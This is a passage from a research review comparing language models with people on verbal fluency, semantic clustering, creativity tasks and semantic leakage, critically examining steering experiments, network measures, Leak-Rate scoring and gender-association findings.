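| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, steering away from switching more than doubled the switch rate. Steering toward switching also raised it, so the rate doesn't rise and fall with the direction of steering, and the intervention may simply be disrupting the list. Steering away from switching also raised the rate at several neighbouring layers.

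In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction. Steering in random directions nearly doubled the switch rate at layer 12, and using the switch direction added little to that. At layers 16 to 22, positive steering was no better than the random control. Negative steering produced fewer switches than the control in most layers, but the rate never fell far below its unsteered level of 0.32, reaching 0.28 at its lowest.

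The random controls also varied widely. At layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, the switch rate was 0.23 in one control and 0.64 in the other. The switch direction had a larger effect than either, but a single random direction is a poor baseline when the controls vary this much. Testing many random directions at each layer would show how often a random direction changes the switch rate as much as the switch direction does.

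### Foraging or suppression

Leckie and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a process like human semantic foraging, in which people leave a group of related words when it yields too few new ones. The results resemble what foraging predicts, but a model that promotes related words and suppresses words it has already used, as Yan and Jia found in models listing cities, could produce several of the same patterns without any rule for when to leave a group.

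Suppose that shark, whale and dolphin have scores of 5, 4 and 3, dog and cat each have a score of 2, and the model never repeats an animal. As it uses up the sea animals, the probability that the next animal is a pet rises from 6% at the start to 17% after shark, 42% after whale and 100% after dolphin. The first pet has a probability of 50% when the model names it, lower than the 58% to 62% that each sea animal had at its turn.

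The example reproduces both the effect of depletion and the drop in probability before a switch. Foraging theory also predicts that longer travel between patches leads to longer stays, but Leckie and colleagues did not test this. Travel time has no obvious equivalent in a language model, because the model does about the same amount of computation for every token.

The researchers' measure of supply also makes depletion hard to distinguish from suppression. It excludes each animal once the model has named it, so the supply can fall after the model names "shark" even if "shark" remains as active in the J-space as before.

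An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that words can remain active after they are named. They had a model read lists of 80 words and recorded which list words were among the 25 strongest in at least one middle layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly all of them were among the strongest once the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were among the strongest at a time.

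The lists moved through four categories in blocks of 20 words. Earlier words from a block stayed active until the next category began, which displaced them within a few words. The authors conclude that the model represents the category as a whole through the words that belong to it. On this account, a category stays active in the middle layers until the list switches to another one. The evidence comes from a larger model that was reading lists, so the smaller models may behave differently when they choose the next animal themselves.

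In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the J-space supply was a better predictor than the whole category only in the last fifth of the layers. Yan and Jia found suppression of used answers at about the same depth in other models, so suppression is a plausible explanation for the effect in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It fits Gemma-2-9B less well, because the effect there was strongest in the middle layers and absent in the last fifth.

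The general switch direction needs a different explanation, since it predicted switches in categories that the classifier had not seen. It may reflect uncertainty about the next word. Less certain predictions are flatter, which leads to more switches. In the example with sea animals and pets, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of starting with a pet from 6% to 18%, although the model has no new information about categories.

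Steering may increase switching only by flattening the model's probabilities, and the steered lists are compatible with this explanation. One list that Leckie and colleagues obtained by steering Gemma-2-9B towards switching includes a firefly, a pangolin and a mantis, which rarely appear early in a list. Researchers could test the explanation by raising an unsteered model's temperature until it switches as often as the steered model. If steering does more than flatten the probabilities, the steered model should then choose animals within a category less randomly than the unsteered one.

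Steering also interfered with the avoidance of repeats. Another list consists almost entirely of farm animals and pets. The paper labels it as steered towards switching, but it looks like the result of steering away from switching. The list contains 21 names but only ten different animals, with cow and goat appearing four times each. Repeating animals lets a model continue the list without moving to another category.

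The low switch rate after negative steering may therefore come partly from weaker suppression of animals already listed. A single example can't show how common this was. The list steered towards switching also repeated an animal, the sloth, so repetition may be a general effect of such strong steering. Reporting how many different animals the steered lists contain would help distinguish a model that stays in a category from one that repeats itself.

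The evidence for a causal switch signal is strongest in the two Gemma models and weakest in Llama-3.1-8B. All five models are small by current standards, with two to nine billion parameters, and all answered the same request to list animals. Leckie and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to larger models or to ordinary prose, which doesn't draw on a set of answers that can run out.

A more direct test of the foraging account would combine the methods of the two studies. Researchers could have a model write a long list of animals while an attention knockout hides every animal it has already named except the most recent, because hiding that one could also remove the cue that keeps the list within a category. If switches depend on suppressing used words, the model should stay in one category and repeat its members. If it still leaves the category after a few animals, something else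 must be causing the switch.

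## How models compare with people in lists and in remote associations

People and language models both name animals in clusters. In recent comparisons, models usually cluster more than people do, with consecutive animals closer in meaning and fewer changes of category. Studies that combine many lists into a network of words seem to find the opposite, with weaker clustering in models. Both results can be true because the order within a list and the variety across lists affect the two kinds of measure differently.

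### Steps and spread in animal lists

Paris-Colombo and colleagues compared 82 people with three models. Before each list, they had the model describe the typical characteristics of an occupation and then answer as a person with those characteristics. Each model did this for all 30 occupations at each of eight temperatures from 0 to 1.

Because of earlier network studies, they expected models to take larger steps than people. Instead, all three models scored lower than people on all three measures:

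| Difference from people | Average step | Distance to centroid | Entropy of step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.106 | −0.025 | −0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.068 | −0.016 | −0.187 |
| GPT-4o | −0.085 | −0.058 | −0.192 |

All nine differences were statistically reliable. They come from regressions that may use a transformed scale, such as a logarithm, so their signs and the ranking of the language models are easier to interpret than the sizes of the differences.

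GPT-4o stays closest to the centroid, but the paper's text and table differ on which model is second. The text names Gemini, while the table lists Claude. The table is probably right, because its direct comparison of Claude with Gemini gives the same order, and the paper's discussion describes Gemini as more exploratory than GPT-4o and Claude.

The entropy result is harder to explain, because splitting at the median keeps the score close to one bit unless a list has many ties. Even a list with three steps, the fewest the researchers accepted, has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Two lists without ties can therefore differ by at most about 0.08 bits, less than half the reported gap.

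The gap in entropy may come from the correction for list length. If the researchers divided entropy by the number of steps and the gap is on a logarithmic scale, model lists 22% longer than the human ones would be enough to produce it. The researchers matched the model lists to the human ones in length, which should prevent this if the models kept to their targets. Longer lists would also shorten the average step, because the steps use cumulative embeddings. But longer lists would not explain the models' low distance to the centroid, because that distance tends to grow slightly with list length. The narrow spread of the models' lists is therefore the best supported of the three results.

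Raising the temperature did not make the models steadily more human-like. These are the temperatures at which their lists did not differ reliably from the human ones:

| Model | Average step | Distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0, 0.15, 0.60, 0.75, 1.0 | About 0.30 to 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0, 0.45, 0.60, 1.0 | None |

Paris-Colombo and colleagues conclude that no temperature reproduces the human profile on all three measures. But without the doubtful entropy score, Gemini matched people on both distances at temperatures of 0.60 and 0.75. A match means only that the test found no reliable difference, and with 30 occupations per temperature it could easily miss a small one. Gemini's steps matched the human ones at 0.15 and 0.60 but not at 0.30 or 0.45, which looks more like noise around the significance threshold than an effect of temperature.

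### Switching between categories

Counting categories leads to the same conclusion as measuring distances. In *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026) compared 699 human lists with lists from four Llama 3 models with one to 70 billion parameters. Each model list started with the first animal from a human list. People switched categories at 55% of steps on average, and the models at 40%.

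The models' moves between categories still resembled the human ones. The researchers calculated how often each category followed every other category, and these frequencies had a correlation of 0.70 between people and models.

Part of the difference in switching could come from how the researchers selected lists. They discarded every list containing a name outside their category scheme, which removed 18 of the human lists but 18% of the model lists. If the discarded lists were the most varied, the remaining model lists would show less switching than the full set.

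An older model switched more often than people. Heineman and colleagues generated lists in 2024 with the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. It switched at 65.3% of steps, compared with 44.6% in the lists that Hills and colleagues had collected from students. The researchers then added a global cue, which favours animals that people name often:

*P*(next) ∝ *P*(next | list so far)^*a* × *P*(next | "animal")^*b*

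The first factor is the language model's prediction, and the second is how common the animal is in human lists. The exponents *a* and *b* set the weight of each factor. Suppose both exponents are 1, the model gives lynx a probability of 0.6 and dog 0.4 after "cat", and people name dogs ten times as often as lynxes. The second factor then raises the probability of dog from 0.4 to 0.87.

With the cue, the switch rate fell to 39.3%, and the lists became much more like the human ones. Their score for shared animals, pairs and triples rose from 0.036 to 0.214, compared with 0.220 for the human lists. Heineman and colleagues conclude that a language model needs a global cue to produce human-like switching.

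This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers took the cue's frequencies from the same 141 human lists they used for scoring, so part of the improvement reflects information about the test data. In the foraging account of Hills and colleagues, people rely on the global cue when they leave a patch, yet adding it to Llama 2 made switches rarer. The experiment may show that Llama 2 named too many uncommon animals, rather than that it lacked a mechanism for switching. Without this cue, the newer Llama models moved between categories much as people do, although they received the first animal from a human list.

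The two human switch rates, 44.6% and 55%, differ even though the data of Lacosse and colleagues include lists from the same experiment by Hills and colleagues. Switch rates therefore depend substantially on the coding scheme and the sample, so a model's rate is comparable only with a human rate from the same study.

### How models process human lists

A model can also process a list that a person wrote, and its predictions then show whether it expects the person's next switch. Lacosse and colleagues did this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, applying early decoding to the layers in the second half of the network. They averaged the probabilities of words that would continue the current category and of words that would start another:

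| Next human answer | Words from the current category | Words from other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the category | 0.0035 | 0.0005 |
| Switches category | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |

Before a person switched categories, the model gave much less probability to the current category but only slightly more to the others. Its probabilities therefore indicated that the person was about to switch, but gave little indication of which category would come next. Leckie and colleagues found a related drop in probability when models switch categories in their own lists.

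These signs are too weak to identify most individual switches. A classifier that used the probabilities ranked a step with a switch above one without 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used the residual stream did so 57% of the time. The residual-stream classifier exceeded 95% when the researchers rebuilt the human lists into pairs with exaggerated contrasts, but that result provides little evidence about ordinary human switches.

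Attention may contain more information than the probabilities. In *Components of Creativity*, Zarrieß, Junker and colleagues (2025) tested measures based on each with verbal fluency data and found that the attention measures were especially good at separating switches from continuations.

### Networks built from many lists

Other researchers combine the lists from a whole group into one network. Each word is a node, and links join words that tend to occur close together or in the same lists. Three numbers describe its structure:

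- The average shortest path length is the number of links between two words, averaged over all pairs.
- The clustering coefficient is the proportion of a word's neighbours that also have links to each other, averaged over all words.
- Modularity is high when most links lie within separate groups of words and few links connect the groups.

Wang and colleagues applied this method in *The fluency-based semantic network of LLMs differs from humans* (2025). According to *Subcategory vs category fluency* (Rofes, van Dijk and Zemla, 2026), the study compared animal lists from 30 people with lists from five GPT and Llama models that played 30 occupations. The models' networks had longer paths, lower clustering coefficients and higher modularity than the people's, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as a sign of poor associative ability.

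Cınar, Robinson and Gedik (2026), in *Does GPT-5 dream of (il)literate minds?*, report a similar pattern in Turkish. They compared GPT-5 with 20 adults who had learned to read as children and 24 adults who were attending literacy courses. GPT-5 spoke its answers through ChatGPT's voice mode, so it had the same 60 seconds as the people. In the networks for fruit, the average path was 4.52 links for GPT-5, 3.51 for the literate adults and 2.84 for the illiterate adults.

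However, the lists had very different lengths. GPT-5 named about 40 fruits per minute, the literate adults 15 and the illiterate adults 10. Networks with more words tend to have longer paths, so list length alone could produce this order. The clustering coefficient for fruit hardly differed between GPT-5 (0.14) and the literate adults (0.15). The statistical tests are also weak evidence, because the researchers had no networks for individual participants and simulated them from group averages.

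In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) compared 106 people with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most human-like of the models they had tested. The task was to name words that begin with F, which depends much less on meaning than naming animals does. They built both networks from the same 197 words, so the networks did not differ in size. Claude's network had a lower clustering coefficient than the human one (0.37 against 0.42), but its paths were shorter on average (4.40 links against 5.32).

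Paris-Colombo and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models' networks have poorer global integration, but shorter paths indicate better integration. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues share only the finding of a lower clustering coefficient.

### Why short steps and weak network clustering can occur together

Despite its name, the clustering coefficient does not measure semantic clusters within a list, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that a model gives the same list twice: lion, tiger, leopard, dog, cat, hamster. One person says lion, tiger, dog, cat, leopard, hamster, and another says tiger, leopard, hamster, cat, lion, dog. Suppose also that the distance in meaning is 0.2 between two big cats or two pets and 0.8 between a big cat and a pet, and that two animals are linked if they are neighbours in a list.

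| Measure | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average step | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Average shortest path length | 2.33 | 1.40 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0 | 0.56 |
| Modularity | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The model's steps are shorter because it switches once per list, while each person switches three times. Its second list adds no new links, so its network remains a single chain. No animal's neighbours are linked to each other, and the path from lion to hamster is five links long. The people list animals in varied orders, which creates triangles and shortcuts in their network. In the model's network, only the link from leopard to dog connects the big cats to the pets, which raises the modularity.

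The pattern that Wang and colleagues found could therefore come from lists that stay within categories and repeat familiar sequences, rather than from related concepts being far apart in the model. The example doesn't explain the shorter paths that Qiu and colleagues found, because the links in that study depend on which words occur in the same list, not on their order.

### Variety across lists

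The example assumes that a model repeats itself more than people do, and the results of Qiu and colleagues support this strongly. Each model received the age, education and number of correct answers of one of the 106 people and had to answer as that person. The totals were almost the same, at about 1,800 words per model, but the number of different words was not:

| Source of the lists | Different words | Words found in only one list |
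|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 128 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 20 |

Newer models were not always more varied, and the effect of extra reasoning differed between companies. Extended thinking reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's vocabulary from 226 words to 137, whereas GPT-5.2 used 139 words at low reasoning effort and 158 at high effort. Drawing each person's list from a randomly chosen model did not increase variety much, because the models' vocabularies overlapped heavily. These mixed sets contained 179 different words on average.

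GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always came within five words of the requested number. Paris-Colombo and colleagues tested the same three models, so a mismatch in list length is somewhat less likely to explain the entropy gap in their study.

Comparing 106 people with 106 answers from one model is uneven, because the people differ in their memories, interests and experience, while the prompts differed in only three facts about the person. A model that gives similar answers to similar prompts is behaving consistently, but it is a poor substitute for a group of people. A fairer test of the variety one model can produce might compare it with one person who repeats the task many times.

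Rofes and colleagues also found a narrow range of words in 50 sets of answers generated with a Dutch version of Mistral, a 24-billion-parameter model. The tasks covered animals, foods and means of transport, along with farm animals, fruits and bicycle parts. Distinct words made up 14.9% of the model's answers and 20.5% of the human ones. The real difference is probably larger, since the model produced fewer words and this percentage normally falls as a dataset grows.

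The model's food lists, for example, lacked breadth. People named an average of 4.5 fruits each when they listed foods, but the only fruits in the model's lists were apple and banana. The model could name other fruits when asked to list fruits, so its narrow choice of foods did not come from a lack of knowledge.

A model can repeat a few words very often and still produce many rare ones. Of the different words the model in this study used, 54% appeared only once, compared with 50% for people. Qiu and colleagues found the opposite for words beginning with F, where words used only once made up a smaller share of every model's vocabulary than of the human one.

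### Naming unrelated words

Listing animals is easier when successive answers are closely related, because one big cat is a good cue for another. The Divergent Association Task instead requires ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible. The score is usually the average cosine distance across the 21 pairs formed by the first seven valid words, multiplied by 100.

This score measures distance within one answer, so it can't detect a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose a model gives the same ten words in each of 100 answers, and the seven words that are scored all have a distance of 0.9 from one another. The model scores 90 every time, yet its 1,000 words include only ten different ones. A hundred people with an average score of 80 could name hundreds of different words. The model would look more divergent than the people on average score, although it covers far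 fewer concepts.

Repeats within an F list were rare, so a single list from Gemini 2.5 Pro would look varied, but all 106 of its lists together contained only 83 different words. Because answers can be varied individually yet similar to each other, comparisons on the Divergent Association Task should report the effective number of words across all answers as well as the average score.

A high score would still suggest that a model can name distant words on request, so short steps between animals in its lists wouldn't mean that distant concepts are unavailable to it. But the score depends on embeddings learned from text. A language model also learns from text, so it may be better at choosing words that are far apart in such embeddings than at choosing words that people consider unrelated.

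### Finding unusual uses for objects

The Alternate Uses Task is closer to invention, because each answer connects an object with another activity. Using a brick as an exercise weight, for example, links building materials with sport. In *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024) tested 220 Dutch students and eight models of that time, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Llama 3, on animal naming and on alternate uses for a brick and a paperclip.

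The researchers distinguish persistent search, which explores a few kinds of use in depth, from flexible search, which moves often between kinds. For example, a list of uses for a brick shows persistent search if it includes breaking a window, a lock and a nut, and flexible search if it includes building a doll's house, exercising and making a coaster. They counted a jump when two consecutive answers belonged to different categories and the similarity of their embeddings was below a chosen threshold.

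People jumped more often between uses than between animals. Among the first 18 answers, a persistent list of uses had 7 to 12 jumps, about as many as a flexible list of animals. The models as a group did not differ reliably from people in how often they jumped between uses, but they jumped between animals much less often than people did. This fits what Paris-Colombo and colleagues and Lacosse and colleagues later found. Two of the eight models, Google's PaLM and a version of Mistral from Nous Research, listed animals only in alphabetical order, so the researchers excluded those lists.

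The strong clustering in animal lists therefore doesn't carry over to every task. Clustering depends partly on what the prompt asks for, so a model's animal list poorly predicts how widely it will search when asked to invent something.

Individual models were also less consistent across the two objects than individual people. The number of jumps between uses for the brick and the number for the paperclip had a correlation of 0.42 in people and 0.22 in models. GPT-4 Turbo was mostly flexible with both objects, whereas Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were mostly persistent with the brick and flexible with the paperclip. Temperature had no reliable effect on the number of jumps.

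An automated scorer gave persistent and flexible people similar originality ratings. It rated the models higher than people on average, and among the models it rated flexible lists higher than persistent ones. This does not show that making a model more flexible would make it more original, because there were only eight models and the more capable ones may have been both more flexible and more original.

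The high ratings may also exaggerate the models' creativity. The scorer rated originality but not usefulness, so an absurd suggestion, such as using a brick as a ribbon, could score highly. Listing unusual uses for a brick is also a popular test, so the models may have learned some of their answers from published examples. In both the paperclip and brick tasks, participants chose the second domain themselves, so the results don't show how well a model connects two distant domains chosen by someone else.

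## How a concept in the prompt pulls the answer towards it

A model that lists "whale" after "shark" when asked for animals is doing what it was asked to do. In semantic leakage, the association doesn't help to answer the question, as when a model answers "eucalyptus leaves" to a prompt about a man who likes koalas. Gonen and colleagues define semantic leakage as an "undue influence" of the meaning of words in the prompt on the answer, where "undue" means that the answer is more closely related to those words than one would expect in natural text.

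In the example of the man who likes yellow and drives a school bus, the colour has its usual meaning, but idioms can also leak a meaning that the prompt doesn't use. In one prompt, a woman got cold feet when it was her turn to speak, and a day later she stayed at home with an injury. GPT-4o wrote that she had hurt her ankle. In another, a woman gave a project the green light, and the man who received it sent out invitations the next day. GPT-3.5 made the envelopes bright green. Neither losing one's nerve nor giving permission has anything to do with ankles or green paper, so the answers must come from the literal meanings of "feet" and "green".

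The associations probably come from words that occur together in the training text. That doesn't explain why a model uses the associations where they are irrelevant, or show whether people would do the same.

### The Leak-Rate

Gonen and colleagues score pairs of answers, one to a control prompt such as "His favorite food is" and one to a test prompt such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". The score depends on which answer is more similar to the concept:

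- 1 if sim(concept, test answer) > sim(concept, control answer)
- 0 if sim(concept, test answer) < sim(concept, control answer)
- 0.5 if the two similarities are equal

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. Here are three invented pairs:

| Concept | Question | Control answer | Test answer | Similarity to concept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| koalas | favourite food | pizza | eucalyptus leaves | 0.10, then 0.70 | 1 |
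| yellow | job | teacher | accountant | 0.20, then 0.19 | 0 |
| jazz | pet | dog | dog | 0.12, then 0.12 | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5, so the Leak-Rate is 50%. This is also the expected value if the concepts have no effect, because each answer is then equally likely to be the closer one. But the first answer in the table is obviously about koalas. The measure counts only the direction of each change, so a tiny shift away from yellow cancels a large shift towards koalas. With only three pairs, a score of 50% is weak evidence. In a large test, it means answers move towards the concept no more often than away from it.

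A Leak-Rate of 78% doesn't mean that 78% of the answers leak. Suppose that a proportion *q* of the answers always move towards the concept and that the rest are unaffected and score 0.5 on average. Then

Leak-Rate = *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2

Under this assumption, a Leak-Rate of 78% means that about 56% of the answers leak, and a Leak-Rate of 70% means that about 40% do.

### Leakage in GPT and Llama models

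Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts about colours, food, animals, songs, occupations and other topics. They gave the prompts to 13 GPT and Llama models at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, usually ten times each. They computed similarity with BERTScore, which matches the individual tokens of two texts; SentenceBERT, which gives each text a single embedding; and an OpenAI embedding model. Every model scored well above 50% by all three methods.

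The scores depend heavily on the similarity measure. For the same answers, GPT-4 had a Leak-Rate of 61.2% with SentenceBERT and 84.4% with OpenAI's embeddings. Comparisons between models are therefore only meaningful when they use the same measure and the same prompts.

To check the automatic scores, two native English speakers who didn't know the purpose of the study judged which answer in each pair, if either, was more related to the concept. Their judgements gave Llama 3 70B Instruct a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, below the automatic scores of 71.2% to 77.3%. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.68 between the two annotators but only 0.39 between the annotators and BERTScore. The automatic measure is therefore more reliable when averaged over many answers than for a single answer. The annotators confirmed that the answers were related to the concepts, but they did not judge whether the connection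 was unreasonable.

The effect also occurs in other languages. When people judged the outputs, GPT-4o's Leak-Rates were 70.6% to 78.4% for prompts in Chinese, in Hebrew, and in a mixture of either language with English. When a Chinese sentence about liking koalas came before the English question, the answer was still eucalyptus leaves.

In all five pairs of Llama models, the post-trained version leaked more than the base model. These are the BERTScore results:

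| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

The difference was statistically reliable for every pair except Llama 2 13B. Gonen and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards specific answers over generic ones, and that an answer looks specific when a concept from the prompt leaks into it.

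Another possible reason is that post-trained models are often more certain of their answers. Lower temperatures also produced more leakage in most Llama models, with the highest rates at temperature 0, although the GPT models showed no clear trend. Suppose a model gives "eucalyptus leaves" a probability of 50% after the koala sentence, and its other answers are unaffected. At temperature 1, half of the answers score 1 and the rest score 0.5 on average, for a Leak-Rate of 75%. At temperature 0, every answer is "eucalyptus leaves", so the Leak-Rate is 100%, even though the association is no stronger. Post-training could raise the Leak-Rate in the same way. The averages in the table cover all four temperatures, so they can't separate greater certainty from stronger associations.

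The effect of post-training also varies with the prompts. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) put an irrelevant sentence before an unfinished one, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". They compared base and post-trained versions of six small Llama and Qwen models. On handwritten prompts, four of the six post-trained models had a lower semantic Leak-Rate than their base models. On prompts generated automatically from web text, five had a higher Leak-Rate than their base models and the sixth had the same rate.

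Köprü and colleagues also found that the mood of the irrelevant sentence influenced the answers. They tried to prevent this by instructing the post-trained models to ignore irrelevant information, but the effect was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the proportion of answers that moved towards the mood of the sentence fell from 65% to 60% on the handwritten prompts and rose from 66% to 70% on the automatic ones.

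### Smaller models

A small model might leak less because it has learned fewer associations. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested this with four post-trained Qwen2.5 models, using the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colours:

| Parameters | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
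| 0.5 billion | 69.3% | 77.5% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2% | 79.4% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| 3 billion | 83.0% | 73.9% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 80.6% | 73.4% | 66.4% |

Smilga concludes that smaller models tend to show less semantic leakage, though not strictly linearly. The smallest model had the lowest leakage score in three of the four columns. The three-billion-parameter model had the highest score in three columns, but mostly because it repeated the concept from the prompt. For example, after a sentence about a cake with tangerine orange icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too. Repeating a word doesn't require an association between different concepts, so these scores overstate semantic leakage.

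The smallest model often ignored the first sentence, so its low scores don't show that it lacks associations. It continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whether the house was charcoal black, emerald green or coral orange. The model with seven billion parameters gave a different answer for each colour, including a ghostly figure for the black house. A concept can leak into the answer only if the model uses the context, so some leakage may be a side effect of that useful ability.

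But larger models don't always leak more. In the Llama base models that Köprü and colleagues tested, the semantic Leak-Rate fell between one billion and eight billion parameters, from 83% to 69% on the handwritten prompts and from 75% to 65% on the automatic ones. The two studies used different model families and prompts, so they don't establish a general effect of size.

### Whether the model is guessing about a person

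These results might only show that a model makes the best guess it can. Someone who likes yellow may be slightly more likely to enjoy driving a yellow bus. The evidence is weak, but the prompt contains no other information about the man, and the model has to give him some job.

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation by giving the concept to a different person. They wrote 246 prompts in three versions each, for a total of 738:

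- The same person, with pronouns: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- The same person, by name: "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- Two people: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

If a model were only drawing conclusions about the person who likes koalas, its Leak-Rate should fall to about 50% in the third version. Chen and colleagues tested nine models. Eight were the base and post-trained versions of two Llama models, a Qwen model and a Mistral model, all with three to eight billion parameters, and the ninth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine remained well above 50% when the concept belonged to someone else, and four leaked more than when it belonged to the person in the question.

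Chen and colleagues conclude that a concept's presence in the prompt is enough to pull the answer towards it, even if the model isn't building a profile of one person. The experiment shows that the prompt doesn't need to connect the concept to the person in the question. But a model that confused Henry with Michael would produce the same result while still building a profile of one person. Asking each model who likes koalas would show how often it confuses the two.

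The control prompts also leave some doubt about whether koalas in particular affect the answer. The appendix describes a control that replaces "koalas" with "animals", but the examples and the main text use the question alone as the control. With the question alone, a model could score 1 because any sentence about animals makes it more likely to name an animal product. Only the control with "animals" would isolate the effect of koalas.

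### Gender associations

An irrelevant concept in the prompt might also affect what a model assumes about a person's gender. Chen and colleagues call this associative gender bias. The model gives a stereotypical answer because a gendered concept appears in the prompt, even though the prompt doesn't connect it to the person. They collected 124 concepts with a stereotypical gender, such as a cosmetics store, a hardware store, ballet and boxing, along with 21 neutral ones.

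In the direct condition, a person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In the indirect condition, the concept is only nearby, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The model then has to state the person's likely gender. The indirect control is "Someone was walking down the street".

When a female-associated concept was merely present, the proportion of female answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the gendered concepts, the indirect shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as the direct one.

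The researchers also measured the probabilities of the next token in the four base models, immediately after the first sentence. They added up the probabilities of female words such as "She", *P*(F), and of male words such as "He", *P*(M), and calculated

shift = ln(*P*(F)/*P*(M)) with the concept − ln(*P*(F)/*P*(M)) in the control

The sign is reversed for male-associated concepts, so a positive value always means a shift towards the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, so the indirect shift was 81% of the direct one. For a female-associated concept, a shift of 0.66 multiplies the ratio of female to male probability by *e*^0.66, or about 1.9. If "She" was half as probable as "He" in the control, the two become almost equally probable.

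Unlike the Leak-Rate, this measure records the size of the effect. It also doesn't depend on the model's answer to a forced question about gender. But neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop, also shifted the probabilities towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23 in the indirect condition. This offset cancels in the average of 0.66, because it raises the scores of female-associated concepts and lowers those of male-associated ones. The rise from 14.2% to 34.8% covers only female-associated concepts, though, so part of it may come from the offset rather than the stereotype.

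Some of the indirect sentences also contain real evidence about gender. One of the four sentences for shops is "Someone saw an online ad for" the shop, and advertisers often choose their audience by gender. Another sentence mentions a friend's occupation, and people's friends are often of the same gender. Waiting for a bus in front of a shop is much less informative. Comparing the sentences would be a useful test, because reasonable inference can't explain the shift if it is equally large for the bus stop and the advertisement.

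### What people would make of the same prompts

Even in the prompt "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", the first sentence may be relevant to the answer, because people usually assume that a writer put two sentences next to each other for a reason. A reader could take the prompt for the start of a riddle or a children's story, in which "eucalyptus" would be a good answer. Gonen and colleagues compare leaking answers to the forced connections in children's stories.

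The definition of leakage refers to what one would expect in natural text, but the Leak-Rate compares a model's answer only with the same model's answer to a control prompt. A score above 50% therefore shows that the concept influenced the answer, but not that it did so more than one would expect in natural text. Base models roughly approximate natural text, since they have learned only to predict it, and they also leak, with BERTScore rates of 66.8% to 71.9% in the first study. Much of the effect may therefore reflect how people write, and post-training may add to it in some models.

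A direct test would be to give people the control prompts and all three versions of the koala prompts, then calculate their Leak-Rates with the same embeddings. If people scored close to 50% throughout, the models' leakage would be clearly excessive. If people scored as high as the models, leakage would be a normal result of completing a text, though it could still cause harm when it affects assumptions about gender. If people leaked only when both sentences were about the same person, the answers about Michael would be the clearest difference between people and models.

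People are unlikely to score exactly 50%, because semantic priming experiments show that they recognise a word faster after a related one. But recognising "eucalyptus" faster after "koala" is different from choosing it as someone's favourite food, so priming experiments can't replace this comparison. Gonen and colleagues left the relationship between priming and leakage for future work.

### Leakage into stories

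Most of these prompts ask for a few words, but a concept can also influence a whole story or recipe. When Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a story about a child named Coral, the story was about a girl who collects seashells in a coastal town. When they asked for a recipe for a blue pan, the recipe was for blueberry pancakes. The recipe is a clearer case of leakage than the story, because human authors also choose names that suit a setting.

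Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether models can keep a concept out of a story. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. The model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one whose secret was a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

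Five of the seven models identified the right story in 64% to 79% of trials, although the secret word never appeared in any story. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Without the secrecy instruction, four of five models in the same study reached 97% to 100%, but those results are weaker evidence of leakage because the prompts said only "Your word is" followed by the word, which a model could reasonably take as a request to write about it.

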